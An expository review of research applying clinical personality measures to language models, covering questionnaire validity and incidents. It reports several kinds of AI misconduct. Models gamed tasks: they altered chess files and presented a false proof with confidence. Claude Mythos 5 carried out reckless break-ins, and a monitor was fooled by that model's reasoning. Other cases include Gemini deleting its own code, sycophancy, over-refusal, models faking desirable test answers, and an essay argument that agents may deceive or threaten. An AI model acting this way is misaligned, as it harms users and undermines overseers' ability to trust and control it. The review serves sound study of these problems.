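Between June and early August 2025, users of Google's Gemini chatbot reported sessions full of self-loathing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. One user had left Gemini to build a compiler. Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* reports that Gemini failed to fix a bug, predicted its own mental breakdown and wrote "I am a disgrace" up to 86 times. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) describes another session, in which Gemini called itself a fool and then deleted the code files it had created.

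In a person, such statements would suggest depressivity and anxiousness. Google blamed an "infinite looping bug" that affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic. A loop could explain the repetition, but not why the model was insulting itself.

The evidence that the behaviour resembles a trait is better. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models a range of tasks, some of them impossible, and rejected their answers over several turns. An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 to 10 for frustration. Over 70% of eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's openly available model, reached a score of 5 or more. The figure was below 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The difference between models was large and appeared on several kinds of task, which is roughly what psychologists expect of a trait.

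Gemma's distress seems to originate in post-training. Before that stage, Gemma and two rival models continued distressed passages in much the same way. Post-training then made Gemma more prone to distress and the other two less so. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, one calm and one frustrated, to prefer the calm one. This reduced its high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%. The effect carried over to questions unrelated to numbers, so the training had probably changed a fairly general disposition. Internal signs of negative emotion also fell, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to hide them. However, the training did not help much once a spiral was under way. When the researchers started the retrained model partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

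Distress also appears in a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's safety report for the model, the *System Card* (2026), describes a session in which a broken tool returned no output. The model tried 847 times, with increasingly unusual workarounds, and wrote comments such as "This is getting desperate" in its code. Meanwhile, activity rose along the internal direction that Anthropic associates with desperation. DSM-5 calls this kind of persistence perseveration and places it under negative affectivity.

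The distress did no harm in that session, but Anthropic found that similar activity sometimes preceded reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by means its developers did not intend. In another session, Mythos Preview repeatedly failed to prove an inequality. The desperation signal rose as the failures continued and dropped when the model turned to a trivial special case. The model finally presented an incorrect proof with confidence. Negative affectivity may therefore be a useful early warning even when nobody objects to the gloomy text.

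### Detachment

The clearest examples of detachment come from experiments. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training set of 1,000 examples based on the DSM-5 criteria for major depression, which is not a personality disorder. In one example, somebody declines a party invitation because they would bring everyone down. The researchers tagged such choices with labels like *withdrawal*, *inaction* and *self-blame*. Withdrawal belongs to detachment, but self-blame is closer to negative affectivity, so training a model on this material induces a mixture of the two domains.

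Soligo and colleagues report that, after repeated rejections, Gemini Flash said it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect", although nobody had trained it to do so. Negative affectivity explains this apparent withdrawal at least as well as detachment does, because it followed mounting frustration, whereas a detached model would have put in little effort from the start.

The manual's restricted affectivity facet covers people who show little emotion even when a situation calls for it. GPT-5.2's replies stayed almost entirely technical under the same pressure that made Gemma's replies distressed, and most developers would want that. Cold replies are harmful mainly when a user needs care, so a detector would have to take the conversation into account.

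*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) measured 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, by having an LLM judge score their replies. Both models showed strong empathy in the role of a clinician without any steering. The traits included *apathetic*, which covers detachment and minimal effort, but the study measured it on test questions, not in real use. No real incident in which a model harmed somebody through detachment has yet been documented in comparable detail.

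### Psychoticism

Chatbots sometimes endorse a user's delusions, such as the belief that strangers are sending coded messages. This isn't necessarily psychoticism, because the unusual belief is the user's and the model may only be agreeing. A researcher could check by presenting the same belief twice, once as the user's own and once as something the user doubts. If the model endorses the belief only when the user holds it, it is agreeing excessively and not expressing an odd belief of its own.

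*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a collection of 20 case reports on AI misbehaviour modelled on medical ones, includes a condition named "Persistent Delusion Under Feedback". Jeong instructed a model to play a merchant, and it kept to its story through 540 signals that contradicted it. This resembles a fixed belief more closely than agreement with a user does. However, the story came from the instructions, several conditions changed at once in the experiment, and Jeong uses "delusion" only as an analogy.

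Eccentricity is easier to find. For example, Lu and colleagues produced a mystical style by strong steering. But they induced that style, and strange prose is not necessarily dangerous.

### Anankastia

Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, because it looks like a harmful one. It resembles anankastia only in part. ICD-11 lists risk-avoidance, stubbornness and perseveration among the signs of anankastia, which could describe a cautious, rule-bound model, but perfectionists usually do too much work rather than refuse to do it. Some refusals also come from a separate safety filter rather than from the persona.

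Evidence from actual use is thin. Jeong reports that user satisfaction was 18% lower because an agent followed every instruction, but the figures come from the agent's own account. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), Gemini described itself as a perfectionist who apologised repeatedly, but this is a self-description rather than an observation of how it worked. Zeng and colleagues included *protocol-rigid* and *risk-averse* among their clinician traits. A psychologist judged both undesirable, and neither model showed either trait by default.

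Anankastia is still worth watching for, because developers could produce it by accident. The AMPD treats rigid perfectionism as the opposite of disinhibition, so a company that trains its model hard against reckless actions could end up with one that refuses too much.

### Burgin's proposal

Mark Burgin, a British doctor who writes about disability assessment, applied all five AMPD domains to AI in May 2026. The essay, *Alignment, the personality dimension*, appeared on the website of the Open University's business school. Burgin argues that a therapist can work on a patient's behaviour without first explaining the decisions behind it, and that AI safety could do the same. Burgin adds that people recognise personality easily, so they can already notice when an AI's character is going wrong.

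The essay is a proposal with no ratings, experiments or incident records, and parts of it conflict with the evidence. Burgin thinks language models rarely lose emotional coherence, but Gemini had done so in public the previous summer. Burgin also equates detachment with a lack of empathy, but a withdrawn person may care a good deal about others. The AMPD places empathy under Criterion A and callousness under antagonism, not detachment.

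For psychoticism, Burgin points to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and to agents that work on one problem for days. A higher temperature may make text stranger, but the operator controls it, so it is weak evidence about the persona. Working on one problem for days is closer to perseveration.

Burgin would treat antagonism as harmful only when it becomes hostile, as in personal attacks or the use of somebody's weaknesses, because agents will need to persuade, bargain and sometimes even threaten to complete their tasks. The matplotlib attack would count as harmful by this standard, but polite, patient deception would not, though it is arguably more worrying.

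### Sycophancy, reward hacking and hallucination

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users noticed that it praised ordinary messages and gave up correct positions under slight pressure. Jeong attributes this sycophancy to training that rewards whatever people like to hear. A sycophantic model is highly agreeable, the opposite of antagonistic, so it would probably score low on a test for antagonism even while praising users' bad plans. A detector based only on high antagonism would miss it.

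The AMPD facet closest to sycophancy is submissiveness, which means adapting to what others want at the expense of one's own interests. It belongs to negative affectivity but does not count towards that domain's score. The definition also depends on the person having interests to give up, whereas a sycophantic model harms the user's interests.

Reward hacking may not require a persona. Jeong cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, told to win at chess, altered the game's files instead of finding better moves. Training rewards a model for results, and altering the files produced the result, so the behaviour may not reflect the deceitfulness we would suspect in a person who cheated. The model could also do this in a polite, even tone. Anthropic's finding that desperation sometimes precedes such behaviour suggests that traits may help to predict some cases, but there is no reason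 to expect them to predict all.

The word "hallucination" is mostly misleading when applied to AI. In psychiatry, it means perceiving something that is not there, while in AI it means producing a plausible false statement, usually because the model lacks the right information. For example, the news site Ars Technica published invented quotations in its coverage of the matplotlib affair and later admitted that AI had produced them. Shambaugh suspects that a chatbot could not open the blog and made up the quotations instead. They were believable enough to be published, whereas a psychotic symptom tends to strike other people as odd.

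Jeong would therefore sort AI faults by cause. Two models may both hallucinate, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions pushed it to answer every question, and they need different repairs. This is a fair criticism of any trait-based scheme. Jeong's own scheme has little evidence so far, since eight of the 20 cases rest on one agent's reports about itself and only one is a controlled experiment. People usually have to notice a behaviour before they can look for its cause, and a trait scale might help them notice it.

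### How an unremarkable profile can hide harm

Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure, and a psychiatrist who assessed it noted high impulse control and no antisocial behaviour. But early versions had, on rare occasions, taken reckless actions that Anthropic considered very concerning.

Averaging is part of the explanation. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 conversations for disinhibition from 0 to 3. If 9,990 score 0.1 and ten score 3, the average is 0.103. Without the ten dangerous conversations it would be 0.1, and no sensible cut-off could separate the two averages. Catching rare harm therefore requires looking at the highest scores as well as the average.

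The average also depends on the situations a tester includes. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and testing, and found no break-ins of similar severity beyond the four it already knew of. But when it recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Probably few of the transcripts offered a similar opportunity. A model's profile from ordinary chats may therefore be of very little use for predicting what it does with hacking tools and an open connection.

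Instructions can have as large an effect as the situation. In an experiment by Jeong, competitive instructions cut the cooperation rate of one of Anthropic's smaller models from 95% to 20%. A profile of the default persona would not have shown this drop. Capability matters too, because an equally reckless but less skilled model would probably never have got its package onto PyPI.

Finally, a model's written reasoning can make its behaviour look safer than it is. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads this reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody could be hurt. An LLM judge rating the same reasoning for disinhibition could easily make the same mistake.

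## What do clinical questionnaires and interviews find in existing models?

Several researchers have given unmodified models clinical questionnaires or interviewed them as therapy clients, rather than waiting for them to misbehave. The models usually answer fluently, and their answers often resemble those of an anxious person. But the answers also change a lot depending on how the researcher asks, so they are hard to treat as a measurement of the default persona.

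### The PID-5 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Mind the (AI) Gap* (Hamalwa, 2024) gave all 220 statements of the PID-5 to four OpenAI models, three versions of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Hamalwa chose the PID-5 partly because anyone may use it, whereas some clinical inventories require a licensed psychologist.

Hamalwa gave the models the statements ten at a time, calculated the facet and domain scores in the standard way, and compared them with published averages for people. The models often scored above the human average, notably on anxiousness, emotional lability and manipulativeness. Of the four models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored highest on every domain except detachment, and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 scored lowest on detachment, antagonism and disinhibition.

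Two versions of GPT-3.5 scored high on anxiousness, eccentricity and emotional lability, which Hamalwa matched to borderline and schizotypal disorder. GPT-4 scored high on anxiousness, hostility and impulsivity, which Hamalwa interpreted as tendencies towards borderline and paranoid disorder.

Splitting the questionnaire into batches causes a difficulty because a model queried through an API has no access to earlier requests unless the researcher sends them again. The PID-5 scatters the statements for each facet across the questionnaire, and if the batches followed its order, the eight statements about anhedonia fell into five of them. One facet score may therefore combine answers from five separate conversations. Researchers would need to check whether a model's eight answers come from the same respondent, as a person's do.

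Hamalwa also used a temperature of 1, which lets a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and reports no repeated runs. We therefore can't tell whether two models differ more than two runs of the same model do.

A comparison with human norms can show only that a model agreed more strongly than the average person does with statements about manipulating others. Hamalwa treats a high manipulativeness score as a sign that a model is misaligned, which assumes that the statements measure the same thing in models as in people and that the scores predict behaviour.

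The disorder labels have the least support. For borderline disorder, the AMPD requires at least four of seven facets in the pathological range. Hamalwa cites two of the seven for GPT-3.5 and three for GPT-4, and only one of the six schizotypal facets, eccentricity. Other facets may also have been high, but a score above the human average is not necessarily pathological. Paranoid disorder is not one of the six disorders the AMPD kept, so no PID-5 profile could meet criteria for it under that model. All of these diagnoses also require impairment, which the PID-5 does not measure.

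A sample report from software for clinicians, NovoPsych's *PID 5 SF Personality Assessment Scoring* (2023), shows how much the missing facets matter. It describes an invented client who took the 100-item version and scored higher on psychoticism than 94% of the reference sample. The client's schizotypal score is only 6 out of 18, at about the 66th percentile, because in the AMPD this disorder also involves withdrawal, restricted affectivity and suspiciousness. Someone who looked only at the client's odd beliefs and eccentricity could easily have overestimated the schizotypal score.

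### Dark Triad scores and the effect of a short instruction

Other researchers have used the Dark Triad, which covers less of the AMPD. The systematic review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that early models such as GPT-3 often had elevated Dark Triad scores, and attributes this to uncurated pretraining text.

Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck (2026), in *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model*, gave the 27-item SD3 to 12 models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. They asked each question 100 times to avoid relying on single runs, and measured how often each model repeated its most common answer. Mistral Medium did so 93% of the time on average, but EuroLLM 22B only 57%. A single run of the questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to the next run for a model like EuroLLM 22B.

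They also told the models what kind of person to answer as. The neutral condition was "human", and the others specified a gender, an age or a religious background. The table compares averages across the 12 models with averages for 998 people, on the SD3's scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | People | Model as "human" | Model as 72-year-old pensioner | Model as Sikh believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 3.20 | 2.81 | 2.56 | 1.70 |
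| Narcissism | 2.83 | 3.13 | 2.80 | 2.77 |
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 |

In the neutral condition, the models scored lower than people on Machiavellianism and slightly higher on narcissism. The narcissism result may be fairly innocent, since some of the SD3's narcissism items concern confidence and leadership, and a model trained to sound capable might agree with them. Changing the persona in the instructions from "human" to a Sikh believer lowered the Machiavellianism score by 1.1 points, nearly three times the gap between the neutral condition and real people. Kratzke and colleagues think religious personas lead the models to draw on moral norms from the training data.

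None of these scores describes the default assistant, because even in the neutral condition the model answers as a "human", which is itself a mild and vague induced persona. The researchers also discarded any reply that was not a valid rating, including refusals. Phi-3.5 Mini gave usable answers to fewer than a third of the questions in the main test, mostly because of formatting errors. If a model usually responds to "I like to get revenge on authorities" by saying that it is an AI and the question does not apply, this method cannot record that response.

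### Models as therapy clients

Khadangi and colleagues introduced PsAIch, short for Psychometric AI Characterisation, in December 2025 in *When AI Takes the Couch*, the study in which Gemini called itself a perfectionist. The researcher explicitly plays a therapist, with the model as the client. The therapist first asks open questions about early experiences, relationships, failures and fears, and then gives the model a set of clinical scales. Most of the scales measure symptoms such as worry, compulsions and dissociation, not the AMPD's traits. They match negative affectivity most closely, and the study provides very little evidence about antagonism or disinhibition.

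Grok and Gemini responded with life stories. Gemini compared pretraining to waking in a room with a billion televisions on, and its developers to strict parents. The Decoder's *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests* quotes it describing its safety training as "Algorithmic Scar Tissue". Gemini also said it would rather be useless than wrong. The Decoder points out that this does not fit how language models behave, since they often fail to admit what they don't know. ChatGPT was more guarded. Claude declined the role, said it had no feelings or inner experience, and turned the conversation back to the human.

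The newest version of the study adds 525 controlled sessions with five versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. In 100 of them, the researchers changed the interviewer's manner but kept the questions the same. Each session ended with the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored out of 21. In people, a score of 10 or more counts as moderate anxiety.

| Interview style | What the model was asked to do | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
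|---|---|---|---|
| Warm therapy | Answer as a client who can trust the therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | Answer as a client, then find and restate a negative belief in each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interview | Answer as a respondent, without emotional reassurance | 0.04 | 0% |
| Boundary-setting | Say so if it would be misleading to claim feelings, and describe its functions instead | 0.00 | 0% |

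The models recognised the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, so recognising a test does not by itself make them give healthy answers. Only one session, in the boundary-setting group, produced no numerical answers, because the model declined every item. The GAD-7 asks about the previous two weeks, but the models had no such period to report on because the researchers had switched off memory and started a new conversation each time.

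It is less clear which part of the framing produced the anxiety. The warm style differed from the neutral one in tone, but it also made the model a therapy client. The cognitive style asked the model thirteen times to find a negative belief in what it had just written, so a high anxiety score afterward is not very surprising. The boundary-setting prompt came close to telling the model to report no symptoms. The experiment shows that framing can move a model from no reported anxiety to a score that would concern a clinician, but it cannot identify a correct score between the two.

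Khadangi and colleagues now claim that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a recurring set of themes about training, evaluation, constraint and worth. They think the framing mainly determines whether a model expresses these themes in emotional or technical language. They leave open whether the models experience anything, and say that human score ranges have no diagnostic meaning for a model.

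The evidence comes from coding each answer for eleven themes, including punishment or shame, fear of replacement, limits, and worth that depends on being useful. In one experiment, half the sessions ran as continuous conversations and the other half started a new conversation for every question. The first answers averaged 2.33 themes in both halves, and removing the history had little effect on the total. The distressed character therefore did not need a long conversation to develop, which makes it look more like an induced persona, caused by the opening prompt, than like persona drift. Continuous sessions did drift slightly, gaining about 0.04 themes per answer, or less than half a theme over ten questions.

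The themes also persisted despite attempts to remove them. The researchers interrupted some sessions with a summary stating that the client felt no shame and did not see its training as punishment. The number of themes did not detectably fall, but the summary mentioned shame and punishment, which may have prompted the model to keep raising them. In another test, the researchers banned words such as "training" and "safety filters". Explicit mentions fell from 17.1% of answers to 1.1%, but paraphrases remained common.

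The stability of the themes is weaker evidence of a conflict than it may seem. Language models are trained and have limits, so an accurate, unemotional answer can contain several of the eleven themes. Some of the questions also ask for them directly. The question that produced the most themes, 4.5 per answer, asked how the model relates to the people who evaluate or rely on it. When the interviewer was neutral instead of warm, emotional themes such as shame and fear of replacement, which a clinician would count as symptoms, fell from 1.78 to 0.40 per answer. The remaining themes, which include training and limits and largely describe how the models work, rose from 1.99 to 2.54.

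A safety test that uses only neutral questions would have found almost no distress in these models, although users who talk to them warmly about personal matters might see a lot of it. Khadangi and colleagues recommend that tests of mental-health products include warm, sustained and repeated conversations. The same applies to any trait questionnaire, because a score from one framing may not hold in another.

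### A psychiatrist's sessions with Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic published a much longer clinical assessment of a single model. An external psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in three or four half-hour sessions a week. Each four-to-six-hour block of sessions stayed within one context window, the text a model can take into account at once, so the model could refer to earlier sessions in the same block but not to previous blocks.

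The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts behind what a person says. The client speaks as freely as possible, and the therapist notes recurring concerns and defences, which are habits that help people avoid uncomfortable feelings. This approach produces an interpretation of one individual, whereas trait measures such as the PID-5 produce scores that researchers can compare across many respondents. Anthropic used psychodynamic ideas to interpret the sessions but did not take them as evidence that the model's underlying processes are human.

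Psychodynamic clinicians often classify personality organisation as neurotic, borderline or psychotic. "Borderline" here is a level of severity, not borderline personality disorder. Clinicians judge the level by how coherent the person's identity is, how mature their defences are and how well they distinguish reality from imagination. The psychiatrist placed Claude at the mildest level, a relatively healthy neurotic organisation. Its grasp of reality was excellent and its defences were mature, mainly intellectualisation (thinking about a feeling instead of having it) and compliance. Only its mildly unclear sense of identity suggested the borderline level.

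Claude's main concerns in the sessions were loneliness and discontinuity, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. Its main emotional states were curiosity and anxiety. The psychiatrist also noted self-monitoring and exaggerated worry. In AMPD terms, the worry resembles the anxiousness facet, while the remarks on identity are closer to Criterion A. But the psychiatrist did not rate any AMPD facets, so the results are not directly comparable with Hamalwa's scores.

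The themes overlap with those of PsAIch, in which ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini also tied their worth to being useful. Developers train all of these models to be useful, which might give them a similar disposition. Their training data also includes therapy transcripts and stories about machines that fear being replaced, and the models may combine the two when asked about their inner lives. The results of the two studies don't distinguish between these explanations.

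The psychiatrist found Claude "hyper-attuned" to the therapist's every word. This is a possible problem for the method, because a model that follows an interviewer so closely may supply whatever the interviewer seems to be looking for. There is some evidence against this worry. Eleos AI Research, a group that studies AI welfare, held 259 interviews with two other early versions of the model and found them significantly less suggestible than the older Claude Opus 4 on questions about AI welfare. This comparison does not show that Mythos Preview resists suggestion in general.

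Anthropic also reports only one psychiatrist's reading of one model, and a second psychiatrist might have reached a different view.

The psychiatrist also wrote a test for Anthropic to run on several models, with 400 emotionally charged prompts designed to trigger eight defences, such as denial and projection, and 75 control prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers and found a defence in 2% of Mythos Preview's responses, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4, 11% for Opus 4.1 and 4% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The drop since Opus 4 is large, but the difference between 4% and 2% is only about ten answers. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may share the tested models' standard for a healthy answer. Because each prompt was given on its own, the test could miss defences that appear only over a long conversation. The test rarely detected any defence, although the psychiatrist considered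 intellectualisation one of Claude's predominant habits in the sessions.

Anthropic calls the assessments exploratory and says their implications for real-world behaviour are hard to predict. It lists as limitations that only so much text fits in one context, that the model has no memory between contexts, and that it has no life history in the ordinary sense. The lack of a life history is a particular problem for a psychodynamic approach, which normally connects a person's present conflicts with their past.

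Anthropic nevertheless predicted that Mythos Preview would be mildly rigid, suppress its distress in order to perform, and evaluate its own behaviour accurately even under internal conflict. The last prediction looks optimistic given the later break-ins by Claude Mythos 5, in which that model's reasoning discounted evidence that its target was real. Mythos 5 is a different model, so the break-ins do not refute the prediction, but they suggest that a model that reflects well on its behaviour in a therapy session may not do so when it uses hacking tools.

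### When models learn what a healthy answer looks like

Anthropic's system cards for the next two Mythos models include interviews about the model's circumstances but no psychiatric assessment. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 seemed psychologically settled but was unusually sceptical of its own self-reports. Its answers repeatedly included requests for the company to check those reports against evidence of its internal states. Anthropic had already paired some of its interviews with probes for emotions in the model's activations. In September, Anthropic found that the validity of self-reports was also the most frequent concern in interviews with Claude Mythos 5.1. The model's answers often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training.

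This concern is sensible whatever its source. Developers choose how a model should talk about itself, and a calm answer may show only that the training worked as intended. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises the same objection in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) to that model's welfare results, which were broadly similar to those of its predecessors. He thinks Opus 5 may simply be better at giving the right answers to test questions.

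The under-reporting scales built for the PID-5 would not show whether a model is hiding faults, because they rely on faults that nearly everyone has, such as occasional irritation, and there is no such list for language models. A model that denies ever being irritated might be hiding something, repeating what it learned in training, or accurately describing its usual output.

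## Do a model's questionnaire answers predict what it does?

A model that says it never gets irritated may be right, and one way to check is to compare its answers with its behaviour. Psychologists check several properties of a questionnaire before they rely on it. Reliability means that the answers are consistent. Factor structure concerns whether answers to questions about the same trait correlate. Measurement invariance means that the questions work the same way in two groups, such as people and models. A questionnaire has criterion validity if its scores agree with outside evidence, such as observed behaviour, and discriminant validity if its scales for different traits stay distinct. Most studies of these properties in language models used questionnaires for the Big Five or the Dark Triad, so the evidence on the PID-5 is mostly indirect.

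### Stability

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of stability, PERSIST, reported in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave 25 open models the SD3 and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and collected over two million responses. They shuffled the questions into 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In most of the tests they set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all random variation. Changing the order alone changed the answers. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

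A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 3 the other time has a standard deviation of 0.3. That variation is moderate, and averaging nine answers into a trait score removes some of it. Tosato and colleagues compared the models with population norms, not with people who had answered the same questions 250 times, so we don't know how much less consistent the models are than people. Smaller models varied more than large ones.

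Some obvious remedies made the answers less consistent. Models that reasoned in writing before they answered were usually less consistent, apparently because they wrote different justifications on different runs. Keeping the earlier questions in the conversation made the four largest models more consistent but the 19 smaller ones less so. Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the items to suit a language model. For example, they changed a statement about being willing to tell people anything for personal gain to "Truth is secondary to reaching a goal", but answers to the new items were no more consistent.

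The experiment included two clinical personas based on DSM-5, one antisocial and one with schizophrenia (which is not a personality disorder). Both raised scores on undesirable traits, but only the schizophrenia persona made answers significantly more variable. Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency might itself be a sign of misalignment. The antisocial persona, which a safety team would worry about more, gives this idea little support.

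### Agreement bias

Some respondents tend to agree with any statement. Psychologists call this acquiescence, or agreement bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in people. Psychologists usually guard against it by including reverse-keyed items. A neuroticism scale might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", and a person's agreement with both probably tells us little about their neuroticism.

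Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use this idea to separate the trait from the bias. Let F be the average answer to the forward-keyed items, R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before any reversal, and m the midpoint of the scale. Then

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier who answers 4 to the forward items and 2 to the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire had only forward items, both would score 4 and look equally neurotic.

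Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. In people, F and R correlated negatively, at −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the trait. This was expected, because worriers agree with one kind of item and disagree with the other. Across the models, the correlations were positive, at 0.61 to 0.81. If r is this correlation, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + r) / 2. For neuroticism, that gives (1 + 0.68) / 2, or 84%, in models and (1 − 0.82) / 2, or 9%, in people. Across all five traits, the share was 81% to 90% in models and 9% to 16% in people.

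These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any single answer is bias. If the models hardly differ in neuroticism, even a modest bias will account for most of the differences in their scores. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so the bias is not simply the sycophancy that training can produce. The ten proprietary models did better than the open ones. Their bias was about the same as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly double on openness and extraversion.

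The bias also makes Cronbach's alpha a less reliable check. Across 29 personality and risk measures, the models' answers looked less consistent the more reverse-keyed items a measure had, with a correlation of −0.95. On measures with few or no reversed items, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which a psychologist would normally consider good. On balanced measures, consistency fell to about zero. The same happened with behavioural tasks, where a model might prefer option B regardless of which option was risky.

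### Answers that look good

Reverse-keyed items do not protect against a respondent who understands the questions and gives the desirable answer. A model that answers this way will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", and the formulas above will give it a low neuroticism score. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of distortion ends up in the trait score.

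In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) measured the Dark Triad in seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3, to see how much the models adjust their answers to the situation. They used about 1,000 short scenarios per trait, each with two answers typical of a high scorer and two typical of a low scorer. In the baseline condition, they told the model that its answers were private and nobody would judge them. In other conditions, they said the answers were part of a job application or a court assessment, but didn't say how to respond.

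When the job was at a psychological treatment centre, most models lowered their scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism, and all seven lowered their scores for psychopathy. Most raised their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores when the job was to restructure a company at its employees' expense. This increase may have a fairly innocent explanation, since the job arguably calls for some ruthlessness. The court assessments had smaller and less consistent effects.

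Popa and colleagues then explicitly told the models to appear ruthless. For most models, the share of high-scoring answers on Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. This induced persona mainly shows that the models can follow the instruction. The implicit versions are more relevant to safety evaluations, where some answers also look better than others. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) cites earlier work by Salecha and colleagues in which models' scores moved towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more questions. The shift was larger in more capable models.

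### Do the questions work as they do in people?

If a questionnaire measures the same traits in models as in people, its items should form the same groups in both. Dorner and colleagues, whose results Contreras summarises, gave three models a Big Five questionnaire and could not recover the grouping found in people. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to related items agree, still looked acceptable.

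*Large language models as psychometric laboratories* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) compared answers from 111 Italian students with answers that GPT-4 Turbo gave 150 times in the role of an Italian student, and another 150 times in that role with a specific age, sex, subject and living situation. The model's answers varied too little and were too favourable. The correlations among the five traits resembled the students' only modestly in the first set (0.37) and hardly at all in the second (0.08). These figures are rough, because five traits give only ten correlations. A model that imitates students badly could also still describe its default persona well.

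There is some evidence that models' questionnaire answers have a human-like structure. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after post-training. After post-training, models that reported more self-regulation also reported more conscientiousness, agreeableness, openness and extraversion, and less neuroticism. These relationships mostly match those found in people. However, a general tendency to give socially desirable answers would produce the same pattern.

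Measurement invariance is a stricter requirement. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for tests designed specifically for AI, writes the answer to each item as

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

Measurement invariance requires a questionnaire item to have the same baseline and loading for people and models. The baseline is how readily respondents endorse the item at a given level of the trait, and the loading is how strongly the trait affects the answer. Suppose a person and a model are equally anxious, but training has made the model readier to admit to any weakness. The model's baseline is then higher, so it scores higher even though it is no more anxious. Dorner and colleagues found agreement bias of up to 1.5 points on a five-point scale, and bias of this kind makes human norms misleading for models.

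The requirement is disputed even for people. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, reports that a well-known index of human values fails strict invariance across countries and that the index's creator rejects the strict standard. It is reasonable to tolerate some failure when comparing Swedes with Italians, because both have childhoods, bodies and jobs. We have less reason to assume that small failures are harmless with language models. A developer who compares a model's scores only with its own earlier scores can ignore human norms, but still has to assume that retraining did not change how the model interprets the questions.

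### A questionnaire written for AI models

Poor results on the Big Five could mean that models describe themselves badly, or that human traits are the wrong things to ask about. Contreras tried to separate these explanations with a questionnaire about behaviour that varies among language models, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing with the user and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. It had 300 items, made up of 240 direct statements and 60 short scenarios. Contreras gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, always in a new conversation.

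Factor analysis of the direct statements produced five traits: responsiveness (adapting to and engaging with the user), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal of ambiguous requests), boldness (originality and strong opinions) and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help). Contreras kept the 100 items that fitted these traits best. The resulting questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Alpha was at least 0.93 for every trait, the traits reappeared when Contreras split the data in half, and the scores hardly changed between runs.

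To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five answers to each from all 25 models, or 2,500 in total. Three LLM judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each scored the answers on the five traits, except those from its own company's models. 151 people also rated a subset of 300 answers. The table gives the correlations across the models.

| Trait | Self-report with human ratings | Self-report with LLM judges | Human ratings with LLM judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report with human ratings, corrected |
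|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
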